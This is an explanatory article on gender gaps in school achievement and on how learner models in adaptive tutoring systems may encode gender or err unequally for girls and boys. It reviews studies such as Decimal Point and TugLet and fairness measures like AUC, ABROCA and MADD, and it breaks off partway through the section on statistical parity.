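# Gender Disparities in Learner Models and Adaptive Tutoring Systems

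## Learner models, adaptive tutors and gender gaps in school

An adaptive tutor is teaching software that chooses each student's tasks, hints, pace or feedback according to an estimate of what the student knows or feels. The part of the program that makes this estimate is the learner model. It uses the student's answers, clicks and timing and, in some systems, data from cameras or other sensors. Kizilcec and Lee (2020) point out in *Algorithmic Fairness in Education* that some systems act on the estimate directly, for example by skipping a module that the student has probably mastered, and do not always tell the student.

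Girls and boys get different average results in several school subjects, and they may also behave differently when learning on a screen. A learner model fitted to past students' records can pick up both differences. This raises three separate questions: whether the model does pick them up, whether its estimates are then worse for girls or for boys, and whether anyone learns less as a result. Evidence on one of these questions is often treated as evidence on another.

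### One student in the loop

Suppose Lena, a twelve-year-old using a mathematics tutor, answers 2/7 to the problem 1/3 + 1/4. The software logs the problem, the skill it belongs to (adding fractions with different denominators), her wrong answer, the fourteen seconds she took and that she didn't ask for a hint. The learner model then lowers its estimate of the probability that Lena has the skill, say from 0.40 to 0.25. The tutor compares this estimate with its mastery threshold, the probability at which it stops practice on a skill. If the threshold is 0.95, the tutor sets another problem of the same type and offers a hint about common denominators. Lena reads the hint and gets the next problem right. The software logs her answer and the model raises its estimate. This cycle repeats until the estimate passes 0.95 and the tutor moves her on.

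*Intelligent Tutoring Systems for Generation Z's Addiction* (2020) divides an intelligent tutoring system into four parts. The expert model contains the subject matter, and the student model, or learner model, profiles the student's strengths and weaknesses relative to the expert model. The tutoring model selects the next step, and the interface displays all this on screen.

The software has to infer what Lena knows from what she did. Her answer of 2/7 might come from a misconception or from carelessness, and a right answer might be a guess. The estimate also affects the evidence the software collects next. If the model underestimates what she knows, the tutor keeps her on easy problems, and she gets no chance to show that she can do hard ones.

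### What learner models estimate, and from what

Lena's tutor has a knowledge model, which uses the sequence of right and wrong answers on each skill. This method is usually called knowledge tracing, and its classic form is Bayesian knowledge tracing. Behaviour models mainly use response times and hint requests to detect habits such as gaming the system, which means getting through tasks by guessing quickly or exhausting the hints. Affect detectors infer boredom, confusion, frustration or engagement from the same logs or from faces, eye movements and posture. Risk models predict whether a student will drop out, stop using the platform or do badly on a coming test. They typically use longer records of activity and grades, and a teacher or administrator may act on the prediction instead of the software.

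*Improving prediction of students' performance in intelligent tutoring systems using attribute selection* (2024) combined four sources of data for a tutor called MetaTutorES: activity logs, emotions read from video of the face, eye tracking and a test of content knowledge. Sessions lasted two and a half to three hours. The log variables included how often a learner wrote a summary that added something new, and how often they wrote down what they already knew about a topic before reading the page.

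Some models also combine knowledge with emotion or engagement. In *DASKT* (2025), a knowledge-tracing method that takes emotion into account, each entry in a student's record contains the problem, the concept, one of four emotional states, and the response. *A Survey of Knowledge Tracing* (2021) describes two earlier designs by Schultz and Arroyo. The first tracks knowledge and engagement side by side and lets both influence performance. The second has only one hidden quantity and treats both engagement and performance as signs of it. Under the second design, a student who seems disengaged can get a lower knowledge estimate than a classmate who gave the same answers. So if a detector misread engagement more often in girls, or in boys, the error would affect the knowledge estimate and, through it, the choice of the next task.

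### Where girls and boys stand now

The newest large comparison is PISA 2025, a test of 15-year-olds by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. More than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took it, according to the OECD's *International launch of PISA 2025* (2026). The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* reports that, on average across OECD countries, girls scored 30 points higher than boys in reading and one point higher in science, while boys scored 13 points higher in mathematics. Students around 15 typically gain about 20 points in a year of schooling, so the reading gap equals roughly a year and a half and the mathematics gap about two thirds of a year. These conversions are rough, and the OECD advises caution in using the 20-point figure.

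The main source for younger students is the IEA, an international association that runs TIMSS (mathematics and science) and PIRLS (reading). The table shows its averages alongside those of PISA. The IEA averages come from its *Average Mathematics Achievement for Girls and Boys* (2024), *Average Science Achievement for Girls and Boys* (2024) and *Results by Gender*. PISA, TIMSS and PIRLS use different scales, so their points are not equivalent.

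| Assessment | Students | Mathematics | Reading | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PISA 2025 (OECD) | Age 15 | Boys +13 | Girls +30 | Girls +1 |
| TIMSS 2023 (IEA, IEA) | Grade 8 | Boys +6 | – | Girls +3 |
| TIMSS 2023 (IEA, IEA) | Grade 4 | Boys +11 | – | Girls +1 |
| PIRLS 2021 (IEA) | Grade 4, in some countries grade 5 | – | Girls +18 | – |

Boys are behind in reading, then, and girls are behind in mathematics. In science the averages barely differ.

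Gender gaps in mathematics vary considerably between countries. *Average Achievement for Girls and Boys (Grade 4)* (von Davier, Kennedy and colleagues, 2024) reports that fourth-grade boys were significantly ahead in 40 of 58 countries and girls in one, South Africa, where they led by 29 points. In eighth grade, boys were significantly ahead in 21 of 42 countries, including England by 26 points, and girls in four, including Oman by 15 points. Developers who tested a mathematics tutor only on pupils in England would find the opposite gap among pupils in Oman.

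Averages also hide gender gaps among the weakest and strongest students, which matter for software because it often targets one end of the class. In PISA 2025 mathematics, boys led by 3 points among the weakest students and by 24 among the strongest. In science, girls led by 12 points among the weakest and boys by 10 among the strongest, so the average gap was nearly zero. In reading, 37% of boys and 25% of girls scored below the baseline level; in mathematics, 33% of boys and 36% of girls did. A remedial reading program will therefore enrol many more boys than girls, while a remedial mathematics program will enrol similar numbers of each.

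Between 2022 and 2025, girls' average lead in reading across the OECD grew by five points, and boys' average lead in mathematics grew by four. In *Girls Losing Ground*, Eck, Hencke and colleagues (2026) followed 47 education systems that took part in at least four rounds of TIMSS at fourth grade. In 2023 boys had a significant lead in mathematics in 81% of these systems, the highest share since the study began in 1995, and girls had one in no system. A count of significant gaps is a poor guide to their size, but the trend held when the brief separated gaps of ten points or more from trivial ones. Eck and colleagues attribute the differences to experience rather than ability, naming stereotypes, teachers' expectations and girls' lower confidence in mathematics. Logs from 2015 come from a population with a smaller mathematics gap than today's, so the predictions of a learner model fitted to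 them may be outdated.

A gap in scores on one date can also differ from the gap in how much students learn over time. Swedish boys led girls by 7 points in eighth-grade mathematics in TIMSS 2023. Over the following school year, the girls gained 16 points and the boys 7, according to the IEA's *Average Growth in Mathematics Achievement for Girls and Boys* (2025). The pattern was similar in South Korea, where girls gained 11 points and boys 5, while in Jordan both groups gained 17. These results come from ordinary schooling, not a test of tutoring software, but they show why a study of tutors needs scores from before and after.

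### How data record gender

The IEA takes each student's gender from school tracking data and reports two categories, girls and boys. Tutoring logs often omit gender. The four-field record in *DASKT* has no gender field, and Lena's log would not directly show that she is a girl, because the tutor can run without that information. Anyone who wants to compare the model's errors for girls and boys has to link the logs to a school register or ask the students, and will lose students whose records can't be linked or who decline to answer. If the missing students differ from the rest, the comparison will be biased.

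Paquette and colleagues surveyed educational data mining papers and found that many did not report the populations on which the models had been tested, according to Baker and Hawn's *Algorithmic Bias in Education*. Of the papers that included demographic data in their analyses, about half used at least one demographic attribute as a predictor but did not use demographics to test or validate the model. An audit needs demographic data mainly for testing and validation.

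A register with only two categories, girl and boy, leaves out students who are neither and misclassifies transgender students whose entry does not match their gender. The entry also does not show whether the school meant to record sex or gender. A third category would help only partly, because few students would fall into it and models tend to do badly for groups with few examples. Baker and Hawn mention a graduation predictor that worked poorly for indigenous learners, who made up a very small part of the sample. With so few students in the third category, even measuring a model's error for them would be difficult.

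A learner model can still reflect gender when the gender field is left out. Kizilcec and Lee give the example of a college admissions algorithm that never receives applicants' race but can still rank one racial group disproportionately low, because the historical data behind it contain old patterns of bias. In a tutoring system, a recorded habit that is more common among girls or boys could act as a proxy for gender.

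### Five questions to keep apart

A claim that a tutor is "biased against girls" could be an answer to any of these:

- Do girls and boys behave differently in the software?
- Does the model encode gender, so that someone could recover it from the model's inputs or internal values better than by chance?
- Is the model less accurate for one group?
- Does the tutor give the two groups different tasks, hints or amounts of practice?
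- Do the two groups learn different amounts?

Researchers mostly use "algorithmic bias" to mean only unequal accuracy. Baker and Hawn define it as model performance that is substantially better or worse across mutually exclusive groups, and they set aside bias in the design of the learning activities. Bias in this sense can be measured, and several competing fairness measures exist, but a tutor can satisfy one of them and still treat girls and boys differently.

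In a hypothetical class of 100 boys and 100 girls practising fractions, 60 of the boys and 50 of the girls have mastered the skill. For both genders, the model correctly classifies 90% of the students who have mastered it and 90% of those who have not. It passes 58 boys, of whom 54 have mastered fractions and 4 have not, and 50 girls, of whom 45 have and 5 have not. The model makes ten mistakes in each group, so it is equally accurate for both, but the tutor keeps 50 girls practising and only 42 boys.

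Whether that is a problem depends on the effect of the practice. Most of the additional girls need it, and good exercises may help them catch up. But if the exercises are dull and some of the girls give up, assigning the practice leaves them further behind. Distinguishing these outcomes requires measuring learning, because accuracy figures and exercise counts do not show which one occurred.

### What it means to narrow a gap

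Kizilcec and Lee describe three simplified ways in which a helpful innovation, such as a mathematics tutor, can affect two groups that start at different levels. For example, one group might average 60 on a test and the other 50. If both gain 10 points, the gap stays the same. If the lower-scoring group gains 15 and the higher-scoring group gains 10, the gap narrows to 5. If those gains are reversed, the gap widens to 15, even though both groups are better off. Kizilcec and Lee link the constant gap to equality, since both groups benefit equally, and the narrowing gap to equity, since the lower-scoring group benefits more. They add that most studies of educational technology have found evidence consistent with a widening gap, with some exceptions. That finding covers educational technology in general and many kinds of advantaged and disadvantaged groups, so it is weak evidence about gender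 and adaptive tutors.

Whether girls or boys start behind depends on the subject. A tutoring method that raised girls' scores by three points more than boys' in every subject would narrow the average gap in mathematics and widen it in reading.

In the three cases, both groups are assumed to improve, but a gap can also close when scores fall. Serbia's gender gap in PISA mathematics virtually disappeared between 2022 and 2025 because boys' scores fell further than girls'. The cases also compare only averages. In science, the weakest boys trail the weakest girls, and the strongest girls trail the strongest boys. A tutor that raised the scores of both trailing groups could do much good and leave the average gap almost unchanged.

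## How girls and boys differ in tutoring logs, and how a model picks this up

Logs allow a fair comparison of girls and boys only if the software gave both the same work. Adaptive tutors give students different work on purpose, so some of the differences in their logs come from the tutor. The clearest evidence on behaviour therefore comes from Decimal Point, a browser game that does not adapt in this way. It teaches decimals to students of about eleven through 24 mini-games on a map of an amusement park. Students play the mini-games in a fixed order or, in some versions, choose for themselves.

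### Decimal Point

Every round of the game pairs a decimal task with a question about the principle behind it, a step researchers call self-explanation. In a Wild West mini-game, for instance, students shoot four objects in the order of the decimals written on them, then answer a multiple-choice question on how 1.6452 compares with 1.29. There is no penalty for a wrong answer and no limit on retries, but students can't go on until they get it right. A student in a hurry can click on one option after another until one works, which is a simple form of gaming the system.

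In *The Impact of Gender in Learning with Games* (2022), Nguyen, Hou and colleagues reanalysed classroom studies of the game from 2015 to 2019. They kept 624 students (301 boys and 323 girls) of the 893 enrolled. They left out students who did not finish, students with extreme gains and, in the 2015 data, everyone who had used a plain tutor instead of the game. The students took a 52-point test before playing, another straight afterwards and a third a week later. The table gives the results on near-transfer items, which students can solve with the same procedures they practised in the game. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

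| Study | Students | Score before (boys / girls) | Gain straight after (boys / girls) | Self-explanation errors per round (boys / girls) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 70 | 12.1 / 11.2 | 4.1 / 4.4 | 0.81 / 0.64* |
| 2017 | 158 | 13.6 / 11.9* | 3.1 / 3.9 | 0.66 / 0.51* |
| 2018 | 237 | 14.6 / 12.8* | 2.4 / 3.6* | 0.69 / 0.50* |
| 2019 | 159 | 12.0 / 10.6 | 2.4 / 3.4* | 0.87 / 0.68* |

Boys started ahead on these items, and girls gained more every time. The results on harder items were less consistent. Across all three levels of difficulty and both later tests, girls gained more in 21 of the 24 comparisons. The difference was significant in seven, all in the girls' favour. Chance alone would be expected to produce about one significant result in 24, although the comparisons are not independent because the same students took both later tests. Average scores after the game were between 30 and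 40 points out of 52, so the boys had room to improve.

The most consistent difference in behaviour was on the self-explanation questions, where boys made more errors in all four studies. On the decimal tasks, girls and boys made about the same number of errors in three studies, and girls made more in the 2017 study (2.5 per round against 1.8). A description of the boys as careless would therefore apply only to the self-explanation step of the game. Girls took longer over each task on average, but the difference was clear only in 2017 (68 seconds against 47).

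Even on that step, boys' and girls' error counts overlap heavily. In 2018 the averages differed by only 0.20, while the standard deviation was 0.52 for boys and 0.38 for girls. If the counts followed bell curves, a randomly chosen boy would have made more errors than a randomly chosen girl about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Across the four studies, gender accounted for 3.5% to 7% of the variation in these errors.

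### Does gaming explain the difference in learning?

Nguyen and colleagues suspected that boys learned less because more of them were clicking through the options. To test this, they measured gaming from the log by dividing a student's total errors on self-explanation questions by the total minutes spent on them. If two students each make 30 errors, one in ten minutes and the other in twenty, their rates are 3 and 1.5 errors a minute, and the first student is more likely to have been guessing.

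This measure is rough because it can't separate deliberate gaming from carelessness, and Nguyen and colleagues propose machine-learned detectors of gaming as a next step. They also suggest that boys of this age may have weaker language skills and find the wordy questions harder. Poor knowledge of decimals is a less likely cause, since the boys had generally scored higher on the pretest.

A mediation analysis then split the difference in learning between girls and boys into an indirect effect, the part associated with the difference in their error rates, and a remainder. One regression estimated how much the error rate differs by gender. Another estimated how much learning changes with the error rate among students of the same gender. Multiplying the two slopes gives the indirect effect.

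In the 2017 study, girls gained 0.81 points more than boys on near-transfer items, and the error rate accounted for 0.47 points of that difference (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.94), or 58%. In 2018, it accounted for 0.38 of 1.25 points, or 31%. In the 2015 study, the confidence interval for this indirect effect included zero. In 2019, the indirect effect was about zero, although girls again gained roughly a point more than boys, so something else must have produced the difference that year.

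The 58% is also less reliable because the 0.81-point difference was not itself statistically significant. Nor can the method show cause and effect. A student who is bored with decimals may both click quickly and learn little, and slowing that student down might change nothing. The four studies do provide evidence that boys made more errors on these questions, and that in two of the studies a high error rate went with smaller gains.

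### A later study with no difference in learning

Stec, Richey and colleagues, in *Using a Multi-Dimensional Model of Gender to Assess Learning*, tested Decimal Point again, alongside a plain tutor and a new game with the same problems. In the new game, Ocean Adventure, the player chases pirates who have hidden an atomic bomb. In an earlier survey, 74% of boys and 40% of girls had found this story compelling. Stec and colleagues predicted that girls would learn more than boys from Decimal Point, and boys more than girls from Ocean Adventure.

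In Stec and colleagues' analysis of 339 students, boys again started ahead, but girls and boys did equally well on both later tests in all three programs after adjustment for starting scores. In Decimal Point, the girls' total score rose by 3.7 points and the boys' by 3.4. In the 2018 study, which used a test with the same number of items and points, girls gained 5.6 points and boys 3.4.

The teams' different statistics do not explain the change. Nguyen and colleagues compared raw gains and Stec and colleagues adjusted for the first test, but the raw gains in the later study were almost equal too. A lower starting level doesn't explain it either. The later students began with about 22 points out of 52, far below the 2018 group, but the 2019 students also began low, at about 25, and in that group girls gained 6.1 points and boys 4.3. So girls did learn more from this game in the earlier samples,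 but their advantage may depend on conditions that nobody has identified. Nguyen and colleagues also cite five studies of other learning games that found no gender difference in learning or motivation.

Stec and colleagues measured gender with more than two categories, which most studies in this area do not. Students reported their gender identity and then answered 58 questions about the jobs they would like, the things they do and how they see themselves. Items such as "florist" or "taking dance lessons" counted towards a feminine-typed score, and items such as "construction worker" or "going fishing" counted towards a masculine-typed score. Both scores measure how closely a student fits stereotypes.

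Identifying as a girl correlated with the feminine-typed score at 0.53 and with the masculine-typed score at −0.42. These correlations are moderate, and many students did not fit the pattern. The two scores had a slight positive correlation with each other (0.19), so a student can score high on both.

Stec and colleagues used the scores to include six students who identified as non-binary or did not disclose their gender, and who had to be left out of the comparison of girls with boys. They also found a pattern that this comparison missed. Students with higher feminine-typed scores reported more anxiety in the plain tutor, but the researchers found no such link in the two games. When they compared girls with boys, girls reported more anxiety overall, and this difference did not vary reliably between the programs. The link in the plain tutor had a p-value of 0.043 in a study with a great many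 tests, so it needs to be replicated before anyone designs software around it.

### Reading and mathematics tutors

The evidence from tutors that respond more closely to each student is less detailed. Project LISTEN's Reading Tutor uses speech recognition to follow a child reading aloud and offers help when the child clicks for it, misreads a word or gets stuck. In a 2016 paper, Zhuhadar, Marklin and colleagues argue that boys and girls interact differently with this tutor, according to the abstract in Project LISTEN's *Publications*. They base this on Bayesian knowledge tracing and on learning curves, which plot how often students make errors against how many times they have practised a skill.

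Saying that girls and boys interact differently with a tutor is a weaker claim than saying that they differ in reading ability or learning. Their learning curves can differ because one group starts with more knowledge, improves faster or slips more often on words it knows. A reading tutor uses speech recognition to judge whether a child has read a word correctly, so recognition errors can also make the curves differ. If the software misheard one group's voices more often, that group's curve would look worse even if both groups read equally well.

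*Gender Differences in the Use and Benefit of Advanced Learning Technologies* (2013) covers four studies of adaptive mathematics software with hundreds of public school students. Girls and boys used the software differently. Both groups' learning and attitudes to mathematics improved, but particular features helped one gender or the other. Nguyen and colleagues describe one such feature, an on-screen "learning companion". Girls sought help more when the companion was present, whereas boys did best without it. Because how often girls ask for help depends partly on what else is on the screen, a difference found in one version of a tutor might disappear in the next.

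In *Gender and Cognitive Differences in Help Effectiveness During Problem Solving*, Woolf, Arroyo and colleagues found that girls spent more time with hints than boys did in two tutors for school students. The girls also had a higher opinion of the system and were more eager to use it again. The extra time could equally mean that they found the problems harder or that they read the hints more thoroughly, and a learner model should draw opposite conclusions in the two cases.

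### What a request for help means

Decades of research have not produced a simple rule for how hints affect learning. *Context Matters* (Karumbaiah, Ocumpaugh and Baker, 2021) reviews some studies in which students who used more hints learned less, and others in which they learned more. This is partly because struggling students ask for more hints and often learn little, so hints can look harmful even when they help.

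How hint use is measured also matters. Many tutors end a series of hints with one that gives the answer. In one study that Karumbaiah and colleagues review, students who used more of these final hints tended to learn less, but in another, students who spent more time on them tended to learn more. Both findings make sense if some students copy the answer and move on while others work out why it is right. A model that receives only the number of hints would treat both kinds of student alike.

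Some students also avoid asking for help because they feel that it shows incompetence, fear that others will judge them, or want to work alone. Karumbaiah and colleagues describe an experiment by Tai and colleagues, who presented the tutor as a teammate and let students choose to "work together" with it instead of asking for help. Students then sought help more often and learned more. The new button did not change how much mathematics they already knew, so the earlier, lower number of requests had been a poor guide to how much help they needed.

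Hints may affect girls' and boys' learning differently. Arroyo and colleagues (2000, cited in Karumbaiah and colleagues) found that girls benefited more from highly interactive hints and boys from less interactive ones. If a tutor offers only one of these designs, one group will learn more from its hints than the other. A model trained on that tutor's logs could then learn to treat a hint request as a good or bad sign, depending on which group supplied most of the data.

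Karumbaiah and colleagues' own study used Reasoning Mind, a mathematics tutor for elementary schools. They did not know individual students' demographics, so they used public figures for each school. The links between help-seeking, motivation, mathematics performance and students' confidence in mathematics varied with the school's demographic make-up. But a pattern among schools need not hold among the students within them. The method is also poorly suited to studying gender. Schools differ widely in poverty or ethnicity, but most mixed schools have about as many girls as boys. The study is good evidence that a habit's meaning can change with context, but it does not show whether the meaning differs between girls and boys in the same classroom.

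A model can misjudge students if girls and boys ask for hints for different reasons. In an invented example, 100 girls and 100 boys meet the same problem, and half of each group have the skill it requires. Thirty girls and thirty boys ask for a hint. Ten of these girls already have the skill and want to check their method, but only three of these boys do. A model without information about gender would estimate from these 60 students that someone who asks has a 22% chance of having the skill (13 out of 60). The correct figure is 33% for the girls and 10% for the boys. The model therefore underrates the girls who ask and overrates the boys, and the tutor may give girls who already have the skill unnecessary practice. The real pattern could run the other way or not exist.

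### How habits reveal gender

A model without a gender field still encodes gender if someone could infer it from the recorded habits better than by chance. Suppose a class has equal numbers of girls and boys, and 60% of the girls and 40% of the boys show a certain habit. The odds that a student with this habit is a girl are 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. One habit is weak evidence, but a log contains many, and if they are independent, their odds multiply. For a student who shows five such habits, the odds are 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, and the probability that the student is a girl is 88%.

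Only about 8% of girls and 1% of boys would show all five habits. Most students show a mixture, so some clues cancel others. The best strategy is to guess "girl" for anyone who shows at least three of the five, which would be right for 68% of students. With 25 independent habits of the same strength, guessing the gender that most of the habits suggest would be right for about 85%. A model that stores hundreds of details about each student can therefore reveal gender fairly well, even if each detail alone is a weak clue.

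Real features are seldom close to independent. A student who opens many hints also spends more time on hints, takes longer over each problem and finishes fewer problems in an hour, so these four measures largely reflect one habit. If five features always occur together, an observer learns no more from all five than from one, and the probability stays at 60%. Anyone who multiplied the odds as if the features were independent would get 88% and be wrong far more often than expected. But a combination can sometimes reveal more than its separate features. For example, two habits might each be equally common among girls and boys but occur together mainly in girls. Because the effect of combining features varies, how much a model encodes about gender has to be measured.

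A common way to measure this is to train a second model to guess gender from the first model's internal values, then test it on students who weren't in either model's training data. Its accuracy should be compared with that of always guessing the more common gender, which would be 67% in a remedial reading class where two thirds of the students are boys. Because girls are the minority in that class, a student with all five of the habits above would have a 79% probability of being a girl, down from 88%.

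In Decimal Point, boys made more self-explanation errors than girls in all four studies, but this difference alone is a poor way to tell girls from boys. If there were equal numbers of each and their errors followed bell-shaped distributions, guessing "boy" for everyone above the midpoint between the two 2018 averages would be right about 59% of the time.

### Encoding and accuracy

A learner model can encode gender without being less accurate for one gender, and vice versa. Among the 2018 students, boys averaged 14.6 points on the near-transfer items before playing, and girls averaged 12.8. Because the groups differed in what they knew, even a model that measured every student's knowledge perfectly would have given boys higher estimates on average, and someone could have used those estimates to guess gender correctly about 57% of the time.

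The hint example shows that a model's estimates can be wrong in different ways for girls and boys even when its input contains no trace of gender. Thirty girls and thirty boys asked for help, so a request didn't indicate a student's gender. But among students who asked, the estimates were about 12 percentage points too low for girls and 12 too high for boys. Someone who checked only for traces of gender in the input would have passed the model.

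Testing whether a model encodes gender is useful because it shows what information the model could use. A model that has learned a proxy for gender may rely on it when it has little other evidence about a student, such as in the first minutes of a session. Researchers need to compare the model's errors for girls and boys to find out whether it does so and whether this makes its estimates less accurate.

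### Following a group difference through a network

Cock, Saltini and colleagues, in *Investigation of behavioral Differences* (2024), traced group differences from students' clicks through the layers of a neural network to its predictions. Their first dataset came from 254 students at vocational high schools in a European country who used Beer's Law, a chemistry simulation. Students change the width of a flask, the concentration of a solution and the colour of a laser to find out what determines how much light the solution absorbs. The second dataset came from 1,746 middle-school students who played TugLet, a game in which they work out the strength of three kinds of figure from tug-of-war contests and then predict the winners of new contests.

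For each dataset, Cock and colleagues trained a small network to predict which students had understood the material and which needed help. The first layer reads a student's actions in order and condenses them into 16 numbers. An attention layer gives some moments more weight than others and produces another 16 numbers. A final layer turns these into a prediction.

Cock and colleagues compared groups with two methods. The first, differential sequence mining, uses the clicks. It lists every short sequence of actions that at least half of a group's students perform, counts how often each student performs it, and tests whether the average count differs between the groups. The second applies a similar test to the network's layers. For each of the 16 numbers, they took the difference between the two groups' averages, then repeatedly shuffled the students into random groups and counted how often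 the difference was at least as large.

The published results group students by region or country. The Beer's Law groups come from two language regions of one country, with 76 and 178 students. The TugLet groups come from two countries, here called A (468 students) and B (1,278 students). Country A ranks more than 30 places above B on an index of economic complexity. On the test after the game, 48% of students in A and 26% in B showed a high level of understanding.

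Students from different groups behaved differently in both programs, even when they understood equally well. In Beer's Law, about a dozen sequences were more common in the smaller language region and one was more common in the larger. In TugLet, 13 were more common in country A and none in country B. The layers of the Beer's Law network hardly separated the language regions, while those of the TugLet network separated its groups more. The table shows how many of the 16 numbers in each TugLet layer differed significantly.

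| Groups compared in TugLet | First layer | Attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| Country A: understood or needed help | 7 | 11 |
| Country B: understood or needed help | 5 | 0 |
| Students who understood: country A or B | 12 | 15 |
| Students who needed help: country A or B | 14 | 15 |

By the attention layer, almost every number differed between the countries. For students from country B, no single number separated those who needed help from those who did not. The network had become better at separating students by country than at its task of finding those who needed help, even though it had never received country as an input.

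The TugLet model disfavoured country B, the larger and poorer group. Its F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, was more than 0.2 higher for country A, and Cock and colleagues conclude in their discussion that the model favoured A. One sentence in the paper describes the model as biased "towards" country B, which could be misread as meaning that B benefited.

That verdict is based on F1, but the model made different kinds of errors in the two countries. It more often flagged students from country B who did not need help, and more often missed students from country A who did. Missing a student who needs help is usually the worse error, so by that measure the model served country A less well. AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random student who needs help above a random student who doesn't, was about 0.7 for both countries, so it did not show this difference.

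Cock and colleagues attribute this to a signal bias, in which a network learns mainly from the group whose behaviour is most distinctive, regardless of its size. In TugLet, that group was the students from country A who needed help. The network learned to recognise their habits and then looked for the same habits in everyone. The students it wrongly flagged had click sequences almost indistinguishable from theirs. This would explain why the smaller group did not fare worse overall, although people often expect small groups in training data to do so.

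The explanation fits the results, but two data sets can't establish it. TugLet had seven times as many students as Beer's Law, and smaller differences become significant with more students, so sample size alone may explain some of the contrast between the two networks. It can't explain the zero in country B, which was the largest group of all. The layer test also examines each number separately, so it can miss information held in combinations of numbers. In Beer's Law, it found no number that separated students who understood from those who needed help, yet the network predicted this well above chance. The network must have used combinations, which could also carry information about a student's language region or gender.

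In the paper, Cock and colleagues reported results only for language region and country, and they put their analysis of sex and gender in their code repository. Given enough data, their method would work equally well with girls and boys as the two groups. In the Beer's Law data, 108 students identified as female and 135 as male. In the TugLet data, teachers had reported the sex of only 294 of the 1,746 students.

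## Fairness tests for learner models

The TugLet network's F1 score was much higher for one country than for the other, but its AUC was about the same for both. Both results were correct, because the two measures are sensitive to different errors. Anyone testing whether a learner model is fair to girls and boys therefore has to decide which differences matter before choosing a measure. Six measures are common in education research: AUC for each group, ABROCA, MADD, statistical parity, equalised odds and calibration by group.

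The examples below use a risk model that estimates each student's probability of failing the next test. The tutor flags every student whose probability reaches a cut-off and gives them extra practice. The true positive rate is the share of students heading for failure who are flagged. The false positive rate is the share of students heading for a pass who are flagged.

### The ROC curve and AUC by group

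A lower cut-off catches more of the students who will fail, but it also flags more of those who will pass. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible cut-off. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the tutor flags nobody, to the top right, where it flags everybody. Flagging at random gives a diagonal line, and a better model's curve rises further above it. AUC is the area under the curve.

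Suppose a model estimates the probability that each of five girls will fail. The two who will fail get 0.9 and 0.6, and the three who will pass get 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. At a cut-off of 0.8, the tutor flags only one girl, who will fail. At 0.65 it also flags one who will pass, and at 0.5 it adds the second girl who will fail. The area under the resulting ROC curve is 0.83. This equals the share of pairs the model ranks correctly. Of the six possible pairs of a girl who will fail and a girl who will pass, five give the higher probability to the girl who will fail.

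Researchers calculate AUC separately for girls and boys. A lower value for boys means that the model is worse at separating boys who will fail from those who won't. But AUC depends only on how the model ranks students within each group. If a software fault halved every girl's probability, the ranking and the AUC of 0.83 would stay the same. With a cut-off of 0.5, however, the tutor would flag none of the five girls, while it would flag three of five boys with the girls' original probabilities.

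### ABROCA and curves that cross

Two groups can also have equal AUCs and differently shaped curves. Suppose the girls' curve runs straight from the bottom left corner to the point where the false positive rate is 20% and the true positive rate 60%, then straight to the top right corner. The boys' curve bends at 40% and 80% instead. The AUC is 0.70 for both, but the curves cross:

| False positive rate | Share of failing girls caught | Share of failing boys caught |
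|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 40% |
| 33% | 67% | 67% |
| 40% | 70% | 80% |
| 70% | 85% | 90% |

A school with few places for extra help would choose a strict cut-off, and the model would then find a larger share of the girls who need help than of the boys. With a generous cut-off, the reverse would happen. Subtracting one AUC from the other hides these differences, because the girls' advantage on the left of the graph (an area of 0.033) cancels the boys' equal advantage on the right.

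Gardner, Brooks and Baker (2019), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Predictive Student Models Through Slicing Analysis*, proposed ABROCA to prevent this cancelling. It adds up the gaps between the curves without regard to sign:

ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |ROC_girls(x) − ROC_boys(x)| dx

Here x is the false positive rate and ROC(x) is the true positive rate at x. In the example, ABROCA is 0.033 + 0.033, or about 0.067. Identical curves give 0, and two curves that never fall below the diagonal can give at most 0.5. The practical range of 0.5 to 1 that Gardner and colleagues state is the range of AUC, and the averages in their results lie between 0.018 and 0.035.

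Those results come from five models that predicted who would drop out of 44 online courses, tested on more than 1.1 million students whose gender the researchers had guessed from their names. The most accurate model, a decision tree, had an average AUC of 0.715 and an ABROCA of 0.028, lower than three of the other four models, so treating girls and boys more equally did not have to make a model less accurate. The model with the lowest ABROCA, 0.018, had an AUC of 0.558, which is little better than guessing. A low ABROCA means that a model ranks girls and boys about equally well, but it may rank both badly. As Gardner and colleagues point out, a developer could reduce ABROCA to zero by adding random noise to the predictions.

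ABROCA also shares AUC's main weakness. The five girls with halved probabilities and the five boys with the original ones have identical ROC curves, so their ABROCA is zero.

### MADD

Verger, Lallé and colleagues, in *Is Your Model “MADD”?*, introduced a measure that does detect such a shift. They sort each group's predicted probabilities into bins and compare the share of each group in every bin:

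MADD = Σ |gₖ − bₖ|

Here gₖ is the share of girls in bin k and bₖ the share of boys. Suppose three bins, for low, medium and high risk, contain 20%, 50% and 30% of girls and 30%, 50% and 20% of boys. MADD is then 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2. The maximum of 2 means that no bin contains both girls and boys.

Verger and colleagues compared MADD with ABROCA on records from the Open University, a British distance-learning university. They used four common types of model, all with gender as an input, to predict who would pass a social science course. The table gives the results for gender.

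| Model | ABROCA | MADD |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.02 | 1.72 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| Decision tree | 0.06 | 0.69 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.08 | 1.13 |

Logistic regression looks the fairest on one measure, since it ranked the women about as well as it ranked the men. It looks by far the least fair on the other, MADD, because its predictions for the two groups hardly overlapped. Its MADD was 1.72, which means an overlap of only 14%. The width of the bins does not explain this, because Verger, Fan and colleagues (2024) got 1.71 when they repeated the calculation with better-chosen bins in *A Comprehensive Study on Evaluating and Mitigating Algorithmic Unfairness*.

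Verger and colleagues deliberately left students' actual outcomes out of MADD, because past discrimination can distort grades and pass rates. As a result, an accurate model can get a worse score just because the groups' outcomes differ. If 40% of girls and 20% of boys will fail, a perfect model predicts 1 for those students and 0 for everyone else, and its MADD is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. A useless model can also get a perfect score. If the two groups' predictions have the same distribution, shuffling the boys' predictions among the boys leaves MADD at zero, although the predictions now give no information about any particular boy.

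### Statistical parity and equalised odds

Statistical parity requires the tutor to flag the same share of each group:

P(flag | girl) = P(flag | boy)

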